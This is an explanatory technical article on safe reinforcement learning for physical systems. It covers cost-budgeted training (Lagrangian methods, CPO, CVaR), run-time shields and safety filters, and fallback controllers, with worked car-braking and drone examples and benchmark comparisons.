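# Combining verified constraints, calibrated uncertainty and fallback controllers to deploy reinforcement learning in physical systems

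## Why a learned controller needs constraints, uncertainty estimates and a fallback

Reinforcement learning (RL) is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to control something by trial and error. The program acts and receives a numerical score, and a training algorithm adjusts it to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Controllers trained this way fly racing drones and move robot arms, sometimes better than hand-designed controllers. But they come with no assurance that they will avoid harmful actions, which matters far more in a car than in a board game. A widely used remedy is to place the learned controller inside a larger system that adds explicit constraints on what must not happen, an estimate of how wrong the system's predictions may be, and a simpler controller that can take over.

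### States, actions, rewards and policies

The standard mathematical model of an RL problem is the Markov decision process (MDP). *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2026) defines an MDP by a set of states S, a set of actions A, a transition function P(s′|s, a), a reward function r(s, a) and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1.

For a car driving towards a stationary obstacle, the state is the car's speed and its distance from the obstacle, and the action is how hard it brakes or accelerates. The transition function gives the probability of each possible speed and distance a moment later. The reward might be a point for every metre of progress, minus a penalty for harsh braking. "Markov" means that the probabilities of the next state depend only on the present state and action, not on what happened before. This assumption is stronger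 than it looks. If the road may be wet and the state doesn't include wetness, then speed, distance and brake pressure are not enough to determine those probabilities.

A policy, written π, maps each state to an action, or to probabilities over actions. Training looks for the policy with the highest expected return:

J(π) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ) ]

When γ is below 1, a reward now counts for more than the same reward later. E is the average over all the runs the policy might produce, so a rare disaster affects it only in proportion to its probability. The policy this process produces, usually a neural network, is called the learned policy.

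Learning by trial and error takes many trials, so engineers run most of them in simulation, where copies of the robot can train in parallel and a crash damages no hardware.

### Better performance without a guarantee

RL can outperform model-based control in drone racing. In *Reaching the Limit in Autonomous Racing*, Song, Romero and colleagues (2023) trained a policy purely in simulation, within minutes on one workstation, and compared it with two controllers that compute their commands from a mathematical model of the drone. On the physical drone, the learned policy completed 85% of its flights, with an average lap of 5.35 seconds. One model-based controller completed 50%, with an average lap of 5.54 seconds, and the other crashed at launch every time. The learned policy did better because RL could maximise progress through the gates directly, while the model-based controllers followed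 a path planned in advance. When Song and colleagues trained a policy to track the same planned path, it did no better than the model-based method.

Still, 15% of the policy's real flights failed, although it had completed every simulated one. The controller that crashed at launch has a slower version that uses less thrust than the drone can deliver. In earlier work, that version completed all of its flights, with a lap time of 6.12 seconds. An engineer who wants both speed and reliability has reason to put both controllers on board.

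Some failures happen because designers leave a hazard out of the task. *MonoRace* (2026) describes an autonomous drone that won the contest against human pilots at a race in April 2025 but came third when four drones flew at once, because it had no way to avoid collisions.

Moving a policy from simulator to hardware adds further hazards. In *HandelBot* (2026), a piano-playing policy that was strong in simulation got worse on the real robot hand, where the controller and piano keys behaved differently than in simulation. *A Retrospective on the Robot Air Hockey Challenge* (2024) warns that movements that are reasonable in simulation may become unsafe on the real robot, which has delays that the contest's simulator lacked. The organisers relied on a separate safety layer to keep competitors' policies from damaging the robot.

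### Why a penalty in the reward is not enough

Subtracting points for collisions makes safety part of what training maximises. This often helps, but the training algorithm learns from the penalty only after a collision has happened, and on a physical robot each collision may break something. *Safety Filtering While Training* (2024) compares training that relies on penalties alone with training in which a run-time filter also corrects dangerous actions. With the filter, 0.22% of training steps still violated the constraints, because the filter was deliberately softened. The fastest filtered run also reached 80% of its final performance seven times sooner than the fastest unfiltered run.

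After training, the size of the collision penalty determines how much risk the policy accepts. Suppose that hurrying past an obstacle earns 1 point and a collision loses 100. Any manoeuvre with a collision risk below 1% then has a positive expected score, so an optimal policy will always take it. Raising the penalty to 10,000 lowers the threshold to 0.01%, but not to zero. Pham, De Magistris and colleagues (2018), in *Constrained Exploration and Recovery from Experience Shaping*, observe that low collision penalties can produce reckless movement, while high ones can discourage exploration, so that the robot may never learn the task.

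Careful tuning cannot always find the right penalty coefficient, because for some problems none exists. *Position* (Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien, 2025) gives a small example. The problem is to minimise cos(x) for x between 0 and π/2, subject to sin(x) ≤ ε. If cos(x) is delay, sin(x) is risk and the limit ε is 0.6, the best permitted choice has a risk of 0.6 and a delay of 0.8. The penalty method removes the limit and minimises cos(x) + c·sin(x) instead, where c is the penalty coefficient. This sum is concave (it bulges upwards), so its minimum always lies at an end of the interval and never at the permitted optimum. The minimum is at full risk and no delay when c is below 1, and at no risk and full delay when c is above 1.

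An RL policy can get around this by randomising. If it takes full risk in 60% of runs and none in the other 40%, the average risk stays at 0.6 and the average delay falls to 0.4. Kushwaha and colleagues note that the best policy under limits on average cost may have to randomise. But the limit then holds only on average, and in 60% of runs the risk is 1.

Ramirez and colleagues also object to penalties even when a suitable coefficient exists. Anyone can check a limit such as "risk at most 0.6". A coefficient sets only how heavily risk counts against performance, and a team that lowers it relaxes the safety requirement while appearing to do routine tuning. They concede that penalties suit soft preferences, and that a constraint satisfied on training data may fail on new data.

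The best case for penalties comes from work that derives their size instead of guessing it. *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (2022) models an unsafe state as a trap that pays −C at every step for ever. Suppose that rewards lie between r_min and r_max, and that an unsafe action leads into the trap within H steps. At best, that action earns r_max for H steps and −C from then on; a safe action earns at least r_min for ever. Comparing the two sums, the safe action scores higher whenever

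C > (r_max − r_min)/γᴴ − r_max.

With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, C must exceed 0.22 if the trap is at most 20 steps away and about 6.5 if it may be 200 steps away. The proof is sound, but it assumes that each action has one definite outcome, that every safe state has an action that keeps the system safe, and that the designer knows H. It also concerns the optimal policy, which training only approximates. *ROSARL* (2023) derives a penalty that minimises the probability of reaching unsafe states. When outcomes are random, that minimum probability may be above zero.

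### What happens at each time step

The combined system leaves the learned policy free to pursue reward and places the safety requirement outside it. It repeats one sequence at every time step, typically many times a second:

1. Sensors measure the state.
2. The learned policy proposes an action.
3. A model predicts the consequences of that action, with an error margin around the prediction.
4. A check compares the whole predicted range, including its worst edge, with the constraint.
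5. If the range passes, the system executes the action. If it does not, a fallback controller, simpler and trusted, takes over.

Engineers call the check a shield or, for continuous states and actions, usually a safety filter. Goodall and Belardinelli (2026) built a system of this kind in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models*. It makes predictions with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that returns a variance along with each estimate. Nobody has to verify the neural network, because the proof concerns the fallback controller and holds whatever the learned policy proposes. In their system the fallback controller is linear, which makes it much easier to analyse than the network.

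A learned policy, constraints, uncertainty estimates and a fallback controller are each insufficient alone. The learned policy performs well but has no safety guarantee. A constraint such as "never touch the obstacle" rules out a collision, but the system also needs a prediction to identify the action, perhaps two seconds earlier, that makes the collision unavoidable. If the prediction has no error margin, the system will accept actions that are safe only if the model is exactly right. The margin is useful only if it is calibrated, meaning that its stated probabilities match observed frequencies, and even a perfect margin does not determine which action to take. A fallback controller that only brakes keeps a car safe but cannot drive it to its destination. It also cannot help if it takes over too late, so the rule for switching to it matters as much as the controller itself. Goodall and Belardinelli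 assume from the outset that a suitable fallback exists, together with a region of states in which it can keep the system indefinitely. Finding that pair may be much of the work for a drone or a chemical plant.

### Three kinds of guarantee

"Safe" can mean quite different things in this literature. Brunke, Greeff and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Learning in Robotics*, sort the meanings by strength.

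A constraint that holds **on average** keeps the expected total cost of a run at or below a limit d: E[Σ c] ≤ d. If a collision costs 1, everything else costs 0 and d is 0.01, a policy that collides in ten of every thousand runs satisfies the constraint. Brunke and colleagues place this kind of constraint in their lowest safety level, alongside penalties, where the system only encourages safe behaviour. It suits wear or energy use, which a cost budget can cap, but is a poor choice for events that must never happen.

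A constraint holds **with high probability** if it is satisfied with probability at least p. Readers of a guarantee should check what that probability covers. Brunke and colleagues state it for each time step, while Goodall and Belardinelli require an entire run to stay safe with probability at least 1 − ε. A 100-second drive with ten decisions a second has 1,000 steps. If each step is independently safe with probability 99.9%, the probability that the whole drive is safe is only about 37%.

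A **hard guarantee** means that the constraint holds at every step, for every disturbance the model allows. It usually requires strong prior knowledge, such as exact equations of motion, and it covers only the cases that are modelled. If the model assumes that the brakes always deliver at least 4 m/s² and the car drives onto ice, the proof is still correct but no longer applies to the car. Brunke and colleagues note that safety guarantees in general depend on the assumptions in the problem statement.

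### A car, an obstacle and one more step

Suppose the car is travelling at 15 m/s (54 km/h) and the obstacle is 28 m ahead. Its controller makes a decision every 0.1 seconds, during which the car covers 1.5 m. A car braking from speed v at constant deceleration a stops within a distance of v²/(2a). That distance is 225/16, or 14.1 m, on a dry road with a = 8 m/s², and 225/8, or 28.1 m, on a wet road with a = 4 m/s².

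Tyre grip limits deceleration to μg, where μ is the coefficient of friction and g is 9.81 m/s², so the wet figure corresponds to a μ of about 0.4. *On Assumptions with Respect to Occlusions in Urban Environments* (2023) notes that friction depends on weather, road surface and tyre wear, and is never fully known while driving.

The formula also underestimates the stopping distance, because it assumes that the brakes reach full force at once and hold it. *OSC2Runner* (2026), which presents a tool for scripted traffic scenarios in a driving simulator, reports emergency stops from 80 km/h. On dry asphalt, the formula gave 20.6 m and the simulated car needed 28.3 m. On wet asphalt with a μ of 0.4, the formula gave 70.5 m and the car needed 125.4 m. The example uses the simple formula to keep the arithmetic easy to follow.

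| | Gap to the obstacle | Dry road (14.1 m to stop) | Wet road (28.1 m to stop) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brake now | 28.0 m | 13.9 m to spare | 0.1 m short |
| Brake one step later | 26.5 m | 12.4 m to spare | 1.6 m short |

The car's speed and distance from the obstacle are the same on the wet and dry roads. On the wet road, it hits the obstacle at 1 m/s even if it brakes now, and at 3.6 m/s if it holds its speed for one more step before braking. On the dry road, it can still stop after that step with more than 12 m to spare.

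## Training a policy to stay within a cost budget

The car in the example cannot stop on the wet road because it is still travelling at 15 m/s when the obstacle is 28 m away. A policy that slows down earlier avoids the problem. Training can produce such a policy by measuring harm separately from reward and limiting that harm.

### The constrained Markov decision process

A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) is an MDP with a second score, the cost c(s, a), and a limit d on it, the cost budget. A policy's expected total cost has the same form as its expected return:

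J_C(π) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ c(sₜ, aₜ) ]

The problem is to maximise J(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d. A designer can add more costs, each with its own budget. For the car, one cost might count crashes and another might measure brake wear.

Kushwaha and colleagues credit the framework to Eitan Altman's 1999 book *Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, which its publisher describes as covering a single controller with several objectives, such as short delays and high throughput. If the transition probabilities are known and there are few states, a CMDP reduces to a linear programme, which standard software solves exactly. The unknowns x(s, a) are how often the policy visits state s and takes action a there. Total reward and total cost are weighted sums of these frequencies, so the budget adds one linear inequality. A robot has a continuous state and uncertain dynamics, so practical methods estimate reward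 and cost from trial runs instead.

### Putting a price on cost

The Lagrangian method turns the budget into a price. It combines reward and cost in one expression, with a multiplier λ ≥ 0:

L(π, λ) = J(π) − λ(J_C(π) − d)

For a fixed λ, maximising L is ordinary RL with the reward r − λc, so λ is the price of one unit of cost. The algorithm looks for the price at which the best policy just meets the budget:

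1. Run the current policy for a batch of episodes and average their total cost, J_C.
2. Update the price: λ ← max(0, λ + η(J_C − d)), where η is a small step size.
3. Improve the policy by ordinary RL on the reward r − λc.
4. Return to step 1.

With η = 0.01, a measured cost of 40 and a budget of 25, λ rises by 0.01 × 15 = 0.15, for example from 0.50 to 0.65. If the next batch has a measured cost of 20, λ falls by 0.05. The coefficient therefore adjusts automatically, unlike the fixed penalties in the previous section. When step 3 uses proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an RL algorithm, the method is called PPO-Lagrangian, a standard baseline.

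Under certain assumptions, this procedure converges to the best policy within the budget. But the proofs require λ to change more slowly than the policy (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020, *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*). Training may therefore pass through many policies that exceed the budget before the penalty takes full effect. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns against confusing the method with a hard safety filter.

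### Why the cost oscillates

Suppose the cost in four successive batches is 40, 35, 30 and 25. With the numbers above, λ rises by 0.15, 0.10, 0.05 and 0. It therefore peaks as the cost reaches the budget and starts to fall only once the cost is below budget. By then the policy has become too conservative. As λ falls, the policy takes more risks and the cost climbs past the budget again.

Stooke and colleagues recognised this as the behaviour of a badly tuned integral controller, which reacts to the running sum of past errors. Control engineers usually cure it by adding two terms, and the same cure works for the multiplier:

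λ = max(0, K_P·Δ + K_I·I + K_D·∂)

Here Δ is the current excess J_C − d, I is the running sum of excesses (never below zero), and ∂ is the latest rise in cost, or zero if the cost fell. The engineer tunes the constants K_P, K_I and K_D. The K_P term drops as soon as the excess does, which damps the swings. The K_D term raises the multiplier while the cost is still climbing towards the budget. Setting K_P and K_D to zero gives the ordinary method.

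Stooke and colleagues tested this in Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks in which robots seek goals among hazards. With a four-legged robot, the proportional term removed most of the oscillation and kept rewards high. A much larger K_I also removed most of the oscillation, but λ then swung between extremes and rewards were lower.

Later results are mixed. *Saute RL* (2022) reports no significant difference between the feedback-controlled and ordinary multipliers, even after considerable tuning. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) adds an estimate of the disturbance that learning itself causes, but the method has been tested only in simulation so far. *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Song and colleagues, 2026) addresses a related flaw. Because L is linear in λ, the exact best response to any fixed policy sets λ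 to its maximum if the policy is over budget and to zero if it is under. Their method avoids that jump but requires a short numerical search at each update.

### Constrained policy optimisation

Constrained policy optimisation (CPO) tries to keep every intermediate policy within the budget, not only the final one. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, built it on the trust region, a limit on how far one update may change the policy's behaviour. Within a small enough region, straight-line approximations of reward and cost are reasonably accurate. If θ stands for the network's weights and Δθ for the proposed change, each update solves

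maximise gᵀΔθ subject to (J_C − d) + bᵀΔθ ≤ 0 and ½ΔθᵀHΔθ ≤ δ.

The vectors g and b are the estimated slopes of reward and cost. The matrix H relates a change in the policy's weights to a change in its behaviour, and δ limits the change in behaviour. If the measured cost is 20 and the budget is 25, the update may raise the predicted cost by at most 5. If the measured cost is 40, the update must lower the predicted cost by at least 15. If no step inside the trust region can do that, CPO takes the step that lowers cost fastest, regardless of reward. CPO also computes its multipliers from scratch at each update, so they cannot lag behind the cost as λ does.

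The approximations weaken the guarantee considerably. Achiam and colleagues first derive an update that provably never exceeds the budget if it starts within it, but its steps would be too small to be useful. For the trust-region version they prove a looser bound:

J_C ≤ d + √(2δ)·γ·ε/(1 − γ)²

Here ε is the largest amount, over all states, by which the new policy's choice of action changes the expected cost. With δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the bound allows the cost to exceed the budget by about 1,400ε. Even if ε is only 0.1, that is 140 over a budget of 25. The bound also applies to the exact trust-region problem, whereas the program solves a linearised version with slopes estimated from a limited number of runs. Achiam and colleagues therefore recommend a margin, which they create by adding to the cost a learned estimate of the probability of entering an unsafe state soon.

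In the paper's experiments, CPO did much better than the bound suggests. On simulated robots it held the cost close to the limit, while a Lagrangian baseline often over- or under-corrected. In one task the baseline stayed roughly within the limit until the robot learned to run, and then the cost jumped too quickly for the multiplier to adjust. Fixed penalties did even worse. With a coefficient of 1 the same robot incurred very high costs, and with 5 it never learned to earn any reward.

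The recovery step has its own flaw, which *SB-TRPO* (Wagner, Kanwar and Ong, 2025) demonstrates for a budget of zero. A robot might earn reward only in a room where one action is safe and another may cause damage. The best policy is to enter every time and choose the safe action. But an untrained robot sometimes picks the risky action, so entering more often raises the cost. CPO never raises the probability of entering, because avoiding the room is the quickest way to cut cost. If the robot starts by entering 30% of the time, it can never earn more than 30% of the best reward.

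### Why an average is a weak promise

If a crash has a cost of 1,000 and the budget is an average of 25 per episode, a policy can crash in one of every 40 episodes and stay within budget, even if the crashes all happen in the same conditions. Suppose each episode is one approach to an obstacle, the road is wet in one approach out of 40, and the policy always starts braking from 15 m/s at 28 m. It stops in time on every dry road and hits the obstacle on every wet one, but it satisfies the constraint because its average cost is exactly 25.

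Discounting can weaken the constraint further. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, a crash 200 steps into an episode counts for only 13% of its cost. Stooke and colleagues avoided this by constraining the undiscounted total cost, which is possible when episodes have a fixed length.

In practice too, episode costs can vary widely around their average. In a Safety Gym task that *Saute RL* reports, CPO had a mean cost of 16.75 during training, which is below 25, but one episode in ten had a cost of 53 or more, and one in a hundred had a cost of 73 or more.

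### Stricter constraints and what they cost

A chance constraint limits the probability that a run's total cost exceeds the budget b, so that P(total cost > b) ≤ p. It stops a policy from offsetting one disastrous run with many low-cost ones, but rare events take a lot of data to measure. To be 95% confident that fewer than one run in 1,000 ends in a crash, a tester needs about 3,000 runs without a crash. Rare events also make learning difficult, because a policy that crashes once in 1,000 runs provides only one example of what to avoid in all those runs.

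Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average cost of the worst runs, for instance the worst 10%. In 40 runs with one crash, the worst four average 250, ten times the budget of 25. To bring that average down to 25, the policy may crash only once in 400 runs. If the limit applies to the worst 1%, the permitted rate is one in 4,000. This again requires more data, since only the worst runs determine the estimate. *TRC* (2023) combines a CVaR limit with a trust region like CPO's. In the *Saute RL* task, a Lagrangian method with a CVaR limit cut the mean cost to 1.02, although one episode in a hundred still cost 39 or more. The method scored 2.72 on the task, compared with 2.91 for CPO.

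A state-wise constraint applies at every state the system visits. Kushwaha and colleagues give the example of torque limits on a robot arm, where exceeding the limit even once can damage the hardware. A single multiplier can't adjust the penalty for each state, so some methods train a second neural network to set a separate multiplier for each one. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that this worsens the oscillation, partly because the network also assigns high multipliers to safe states near hazards, which makes the robot give up reward without becoming safer.

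The strictest form of the constraint forbids any violation, which amounts to setting the budget d to zero because costs are never negative. Wagner and colleagues point out that J_C − d can then never be negative, so the Lagrangian method can raise λ but never lower it. If λ starts too low, the policy may stay unsafe for a long time, and if it starts too high, the policy stays overly cautious permanently.

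### What the benchmarks show

The broadest recent comparison is in *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026), a fast successor to Safety-Gymnasium, which extends Safety Gym. The comparison covers seven safe RL methods and unconstrained PPO on eight simulated tasks at three difficulty levels. Each combination was run with ten random seeds, for 500 million steps per run. A policy counted as safe if its average cost per episode was below 25. A "win" in the table means the highest reward among the safe policies.

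| Method | How it handles cost | Safe, % of 24 cases | Wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Ignores it | 12 | 2 |
| PPOCost | Fixed penalty | 50 | 1 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | Multiplier | 96 | 2 |
| PPO-PID | Feedback-controlled multiplier | 79 | 1 |
| PPO-Sauté | Adds the safety budget to the state | 25 | 1 |
| P3O | Penalty that grows during violations | 71 | 8 |
| FOCOPS | Trust region | 83 | 6 |
| CRPO | Alternates between reward and cost | 58 | 3 |

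PPO-Lagrangian stayed within the budget most reliably but rarely earned the most reward, while P3O earned the most reward most often but exceeded the budget in more than a quarter of cases. The fixed penalty was safe in 88% of tasks on the easiest level and 25% on the hardest, which suggests that a coefficient suited to an easy task doesn't work on a hard one.

The rankings are fragile, though. On a block-pushing task, changing one PPO setting unrelated to safety raised the reward of three methods from between 25 and 34 to about 81, which put them ahead of FOCOPS. The margin of error on a final score was also large, at about 40% of the mean with three seeds and 22% with five. Learning from camera images remains largely unsolved, as no method learned a meaningful policy this way on five of the eight tasks.

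Other comparisons give conflicting results for the Lagrangian method. *GUARD* (2023) also found it safest overall, while CPO-type methods kept more reward but were less safe on complex robots. In *SteinGate* (2026), the Lagrangian baselines stay above the cost limit. The CRAX result deserves more weight because Tomilin and colleagues tuned every method and were presenting a benchmark, not a rival algorithm.

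Wagner and colleagues tested methods on Safety-Gymnasium with a stricter budget of zero, using five seeds, and measured the share of episodes without any violation. On the task of driving a simulated car to goals among hazards, CPO reached 82%, but its average reward was negative. PPO-Lagrangian earned reward but reached only 45%. Their own method, which requires only part of the possible cost reduction at each update to leave room for reward, reached 66%. Its average cost of 18 would have met the usual budget of 25, even though about a third of its episodes violated the zero-cost constraint. No method came close to perfect safety on the harder tasks, and Wagner and colleagues recommend adding safeguards at deployment.

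*Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees* (2026) reports a newer result that looks much better, with violation rates below 0.5% on two Safety-Gymnasium tasks and rewards close to those of the best baselines. This result is also based on five seeds, and it comes from the method's developers.

### The case for training with a budget

Despite these weaknesses, CMDP methods need only a cost signal and trial runs, not equations of motion. The runs usually come from a simulator, which is a kind of model, but the algorithm never has to analyse it. Run-time checks, by contrast, typically need an accurate model of the dynamics. CMDP methods are also easy to extend. For example, *SPiDR* (As, Qu and colleagues, 2025) adds a penalty for simulator error to the cost and then works with any CMDP solver.

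Training with a budget also means that later checks have to intervene less often. A policy trained only for speed will reach the 28 m mark at 15 m/s every time, and a safety filter will have to intervene at every obstacle. If the training runs include wet roads and the budget is tight enough, training favors slowing down before that point. A policy that reaches the mark at 13 m/s needs 21.1 m to stop on the wet road, which leaves 6.9 m to spare, so the filter does not need to intervene yet.

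## Checking each action before it is executed

Even a policy that stays within its cost budget will sometimes propose a dangerous action. A run-time check can block that action, but the designer must first work out which states still offer a safe way to continue, so that the check permits only actions that lead to those states. A check that only compared the car's next position with the obstacle would, on the wet road, approve every step up to the 28 m mark, where the car can no longer stop in time.

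Shields and safety filters both rest on this kind of calculation, which is easiest to follow on a grid with finitely many states.

### The safety game

Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025), in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, use the example of a delivery drone that moves from cell to cell. The cells that contain buildings are the unsafe states. A south-west wind may push the drone diagonally off its course. To obtain an absolute guarantee of safety, Könighofer and colleagues ignore how likely this is and treat the wind as an opponent in a two-player game. The drone chooses a direction, and then the wind chooses among the possible outcomes.

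An algorithm finds the dangerous states by working backwards from the buildings:

1. Start with the set of unsafe states.
2. Add every state in which, whatever the drone does, the wind has a reply that leads into the set.
3. Repeat step 2 until there is nothing left to add.

Cell 4A, for instance, is empty but lies next to two building cells, 5A to the east and 5B to the north-east. If the drone heads east, it hits one of them. If it heads north, the wind may carry it into 5B. The algorithm therefore adds 4A in the first round, and in later rounds adds cells from which the wind can force the drone into cells like 4A. The running time grows only in proportion to the size of the graph.

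The remaining states form what game theorists call the winning region. Each state has at least one action that keeps the drone inside the region regardless of the wind, and the shield permits all such actions. A drone that starts in the region never hits a building, and the shield never interferes with a policy that would have avoided the buildings on its own.

The model needs only the features that matter for safety. A delivery drone's shield can ignore the temperature and the destination, even though the learned policy needs the destination. With such reductions, current methods can handle models with billions of states, although Könighofer and colleagues warn that real applications may need far more.

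The drawback of an absolute guarantee is that it gives unlikely events the same weight as likely ones. Suppose the car's model allows for ice that limits braking to 1 m/s². Stopping from 15 m/s then takes 112.5 m, so the shield must forbid that speed within 112.5 m of any obstacle, even if the road is icy only one day a year.

### Blocking an action or replacing it

A shield can act before or after the policy chooses an action. In pre-shielding, the shield gives the policy a list of permitted actions, and the policy picks one. Common algorithms, including PPO, have versions that accept such a list. In post-shielding, the policy chooses freely, and the shield replaces the action if it is unsafe. This works with any algorithm, but it can slow learning.

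The policy explores less because the shield blocks some of the actions it proposes. The shield can reduce this effect by substituting a similar action or the policy's second choice. Replacing actions also distorts the learning signal. If the policy proposes accelerating, but the shield brakes and the car earns a good reward, a naive algorithm credits the acceleration. Könighofer and colleagues recommend crediting the executed action instead.

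That correction leaves the rejected action without a score, so the policy may keep proposing it. *RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) therefore makes two updates after an intervention. It updates the executed action as normal and assigns the rejected one a value of zero. This deters the policy from proposing the rejected action again if rewards are never negative, as the proof assumes.

Shielding can also speed up learning. In one of Könighofer and colleagues' tests, a drone had to deliver a package while avoiding a second drone, which they modelled as trying to collide with it. Over five training runs, the drone with a pre-shield never violated the safety requirement and learned the task much faster than the drone without a shield, which eventually earned a similar reward but only after many collisions. The shield already handled the difficult part of the task, avoiding the other drone,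 so the policy only had to learn the route. Shielding can instead slow learning when experience of unsafe states would have helped the policy to generalise.

### Accepting a small risk

When no policy can rule out failure, an absolute shield blocks every action. A probabilistic shield uses the transition probabilities and permits an action if the probability of then reaching an unsafe state within H steps is at most ε, assuming the system acts as cautiously as possible after that action. The horizon H might be the length of the mission or the life of the battery. Without a horizon, even a tiny risk that recurs at every step would make eventual failure certain.

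The calculation again works backwards. An unsafe state has risk 1. In any other state, the risk of an action is the average risk of the states it may lead to, calculated with one fewer step remaining. The state's own risk is the risk of its safest action. If the wind diverts one move in 20, heading north from cell 4A has a 5% chance of landing immediately in the unsafe cell 5B. The risk of the move is therefore at least 5%, and a shield with ε = 0.03 would forbid it.

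Könighofer and colleagues tested shields with risk thresholds of 0, 0.03 and 0.05, using a horizon of 20 steps and a 5% chance that the wind displaces the drone. With no shield, the drone learned to take the shortest and narrowest route between the buildings. At 0.03 and 0.05, it still flew between them but kept slightly further away. At zero, it flew around them. The drone learned faster and received more reward with thresholds of 0.03 and 0.05 than with a threshold of zero or no shield.

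### When every step passes and the run still fails

Limiting the risk of each action does not automatically limit the risk of the whole run. Könighofer and colleagues show this with a thought experiment in which the probability of reaching a bad state within four steps must stay at or below 0.1. The policy can choose a safe action A or a risky action B at each step, and the limit holds if it chooses B at most once. They ask whether the shield should permit B at the second step.

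The shield could permit B, because the run can still meet the limit if the policy chooses A from then on. It could permit B only if the policy did not choose it at the first step, but the shield would then have to track past risks, which is hard to compute and penalises the policy for dangers it has already survived. Or it could always forbid B, but in other models the same rule would forbid every action. Könighofer and colleagues adopt the first rule and acknowledge that the shield then approves B at every step and the run as a whole exceeds the limit.

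*Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of how the risk accumulates. A system passes through three stages. In each of the first two, the policy can take or avoid a 10% risk of failure. In the third, a 10% risk is unavoidable. Suppose the limit is 20%. At the first stage, taking the risk and then being cautious gives a failure probability of 1 − 0.9², or 19%, so the shield allows it. At the second stage, the shield repeats the calculation without counting the risk already taken, gets 19% again, and allows the second risk. A policy that takes both risks fails with probability 1 − 0.9³, or 27.1%.

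Goodall and Belardinelli restore the guarantee by giving each step its own risk limit and requiring the limits to add up to at most ε. They prove that the risk over the whole run then stays within ε for any learned policy, provided that the fallback controller alone would meet the limit from the start. Equal limits can be too strict, though. In the three-stage example, each step's limit is 6.7%, which is less than the unavoidable 10%, so the shield switches to the fallback immediately and half of the permitted risk goes unused.

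They also describe a running budget, which subtracts only the immediate risk of each action and, if the system survives, divides the remainder by the probability of survival. In the example, the first risky action leaves a budget of (0.20 − 0.10)/0.90, or 11.1%. A second risky action would need 19%, so the shield rejects it, but the cautious action needs only 10% and is allowed. The total risk is then 19%, just under the 20% limit.

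Ideally, a shield would make every policy safe and never interfere with a policy that is already safe. An absolute shield does both, but for any risk limit strictly between 0 and 1, Heck and colleagues construct a five-state model and prove that no shield of the usual kind can meet both requirements in it.

For a 50% limit on the probability of failure, the proof uses a system that moves at random to one of two states, left or right, with equal probability. In each state, one action is harmless and the other leads to certain failure. A policy that chooses the fatal action in only one state meets the limit, but a policy that chooses it in both does not. If the shield blocks the fatal action on the left, it interferes with a policy that fails only there, even though that policy meets the limit. If the shield allows the action, it must block the fatal action on the right, and it then interferes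 with a policy that fails only on the right. Whether the fatal action is acceptable in one state therefore depends on what the policy would do in the other, which the current run never visits.

The designer must therefore choose an assumption about the unvisited branches. Heck and colleagues' optimistic shield assumes the safest behaviour there. It never interferes with a safe policy, but it cannot guarantee the limit. Their pessimistic shield assumes the worst and always guarantees the limit, but in tests it permitted no more than an absolute shield. A third kind, which they call saturated, permits a set of risks fixed in advance, for example on the left but not on the right. No further risk could be added to the set without breaking the limit.

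One method of approximating a saturated shield starts with a shield that permits only the safest actions, then goes through a log of the policy's past choices and adds each one if the worst-case probability of failure stays within a set limit. In a power-management task with a 1% limit, a greedy policy failed with a probability of 47.9%. An earlier type of shield, which judges each action separately, did not reduce this probability. The shield built from logs reduced it to 1.0% and still allowed 79% of the policy's choices. In another task, which involved moving along a corridor with a pit, the limit was 20%. The absolute shield allowed 2% of choices there, and the shield built from logs allowed 97%.

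These shields need up to 500 MB of memory and tens of thousands of logged steps, which is manageable for the tested models, the largest of which had 87,000 states. Heck and colleagues also show that the shield should change only between runs. If it changes partway through a run, it can allow an unsafe policy even though each successive version is safe.

### Learning the probabilities from data

All these calculations assume that the designer knows the transition probabilities, but in practice someone has to estimate them. If 100 test stops produce no skids, the obvious estimate of the skid probability is zero, and a shield built on that estimate does not account for skidding.

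Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, replace each estimated transition probability with an interval that contains the true value with a chosen confidence. At 95% confidence, 100 stops without a skid give an interval from 0 to 3.6%. But a model has many transitions, and all their intervals must be correct at the same time. To keep the total chance of error at 5% across 1,000 intervals, each can have only a 0.005% chance of being wrong, which raises the upper end in this example to about 10%. The shield permits only behaviour that meets the limit even when every probability takes the worst value in its interval.

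Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that the resulting shield is safe for the true system with the stated confidence and that, under mild assumptions, it does not exclude the best safe policy for the interval model. This does not contradict Heck and colleagues' theorem, because the two shields receive different information. Here the policy must output, along with its action, how much of its remaining risk budget each possible next state will receive. In the example with two branches, it could assign 100% to the left and 0% to the right, which averages 50%. The shield would then allow the fatal action only on the left.

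The drawback is a more complicated set of actions to learn. Goodall and Belardinelli compared their simpler rationing with ProbShield, an earlier method that also divides a budget among next states. When the probabilities were known, both methods met the safety limits to within measurement error on four small tasks, and the simpler one earned more reward on all four.

In Hamel-De le Court and colleagues' tests, shields built from single estimates often failed to meet the safety threshold when data were limited, while the interval shields met it. With too few samples, the intervals were sometimes so wide that no shield could be built. As the number of samples rose to 20,000 for each state and action, the reward approached that of a shield with perfect knowledge. The proof is stronger evidence of safety than the plots, because each evaluation used only 15 episodes and the tests used only three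 random seeds, which makes the safety measurements coarse.

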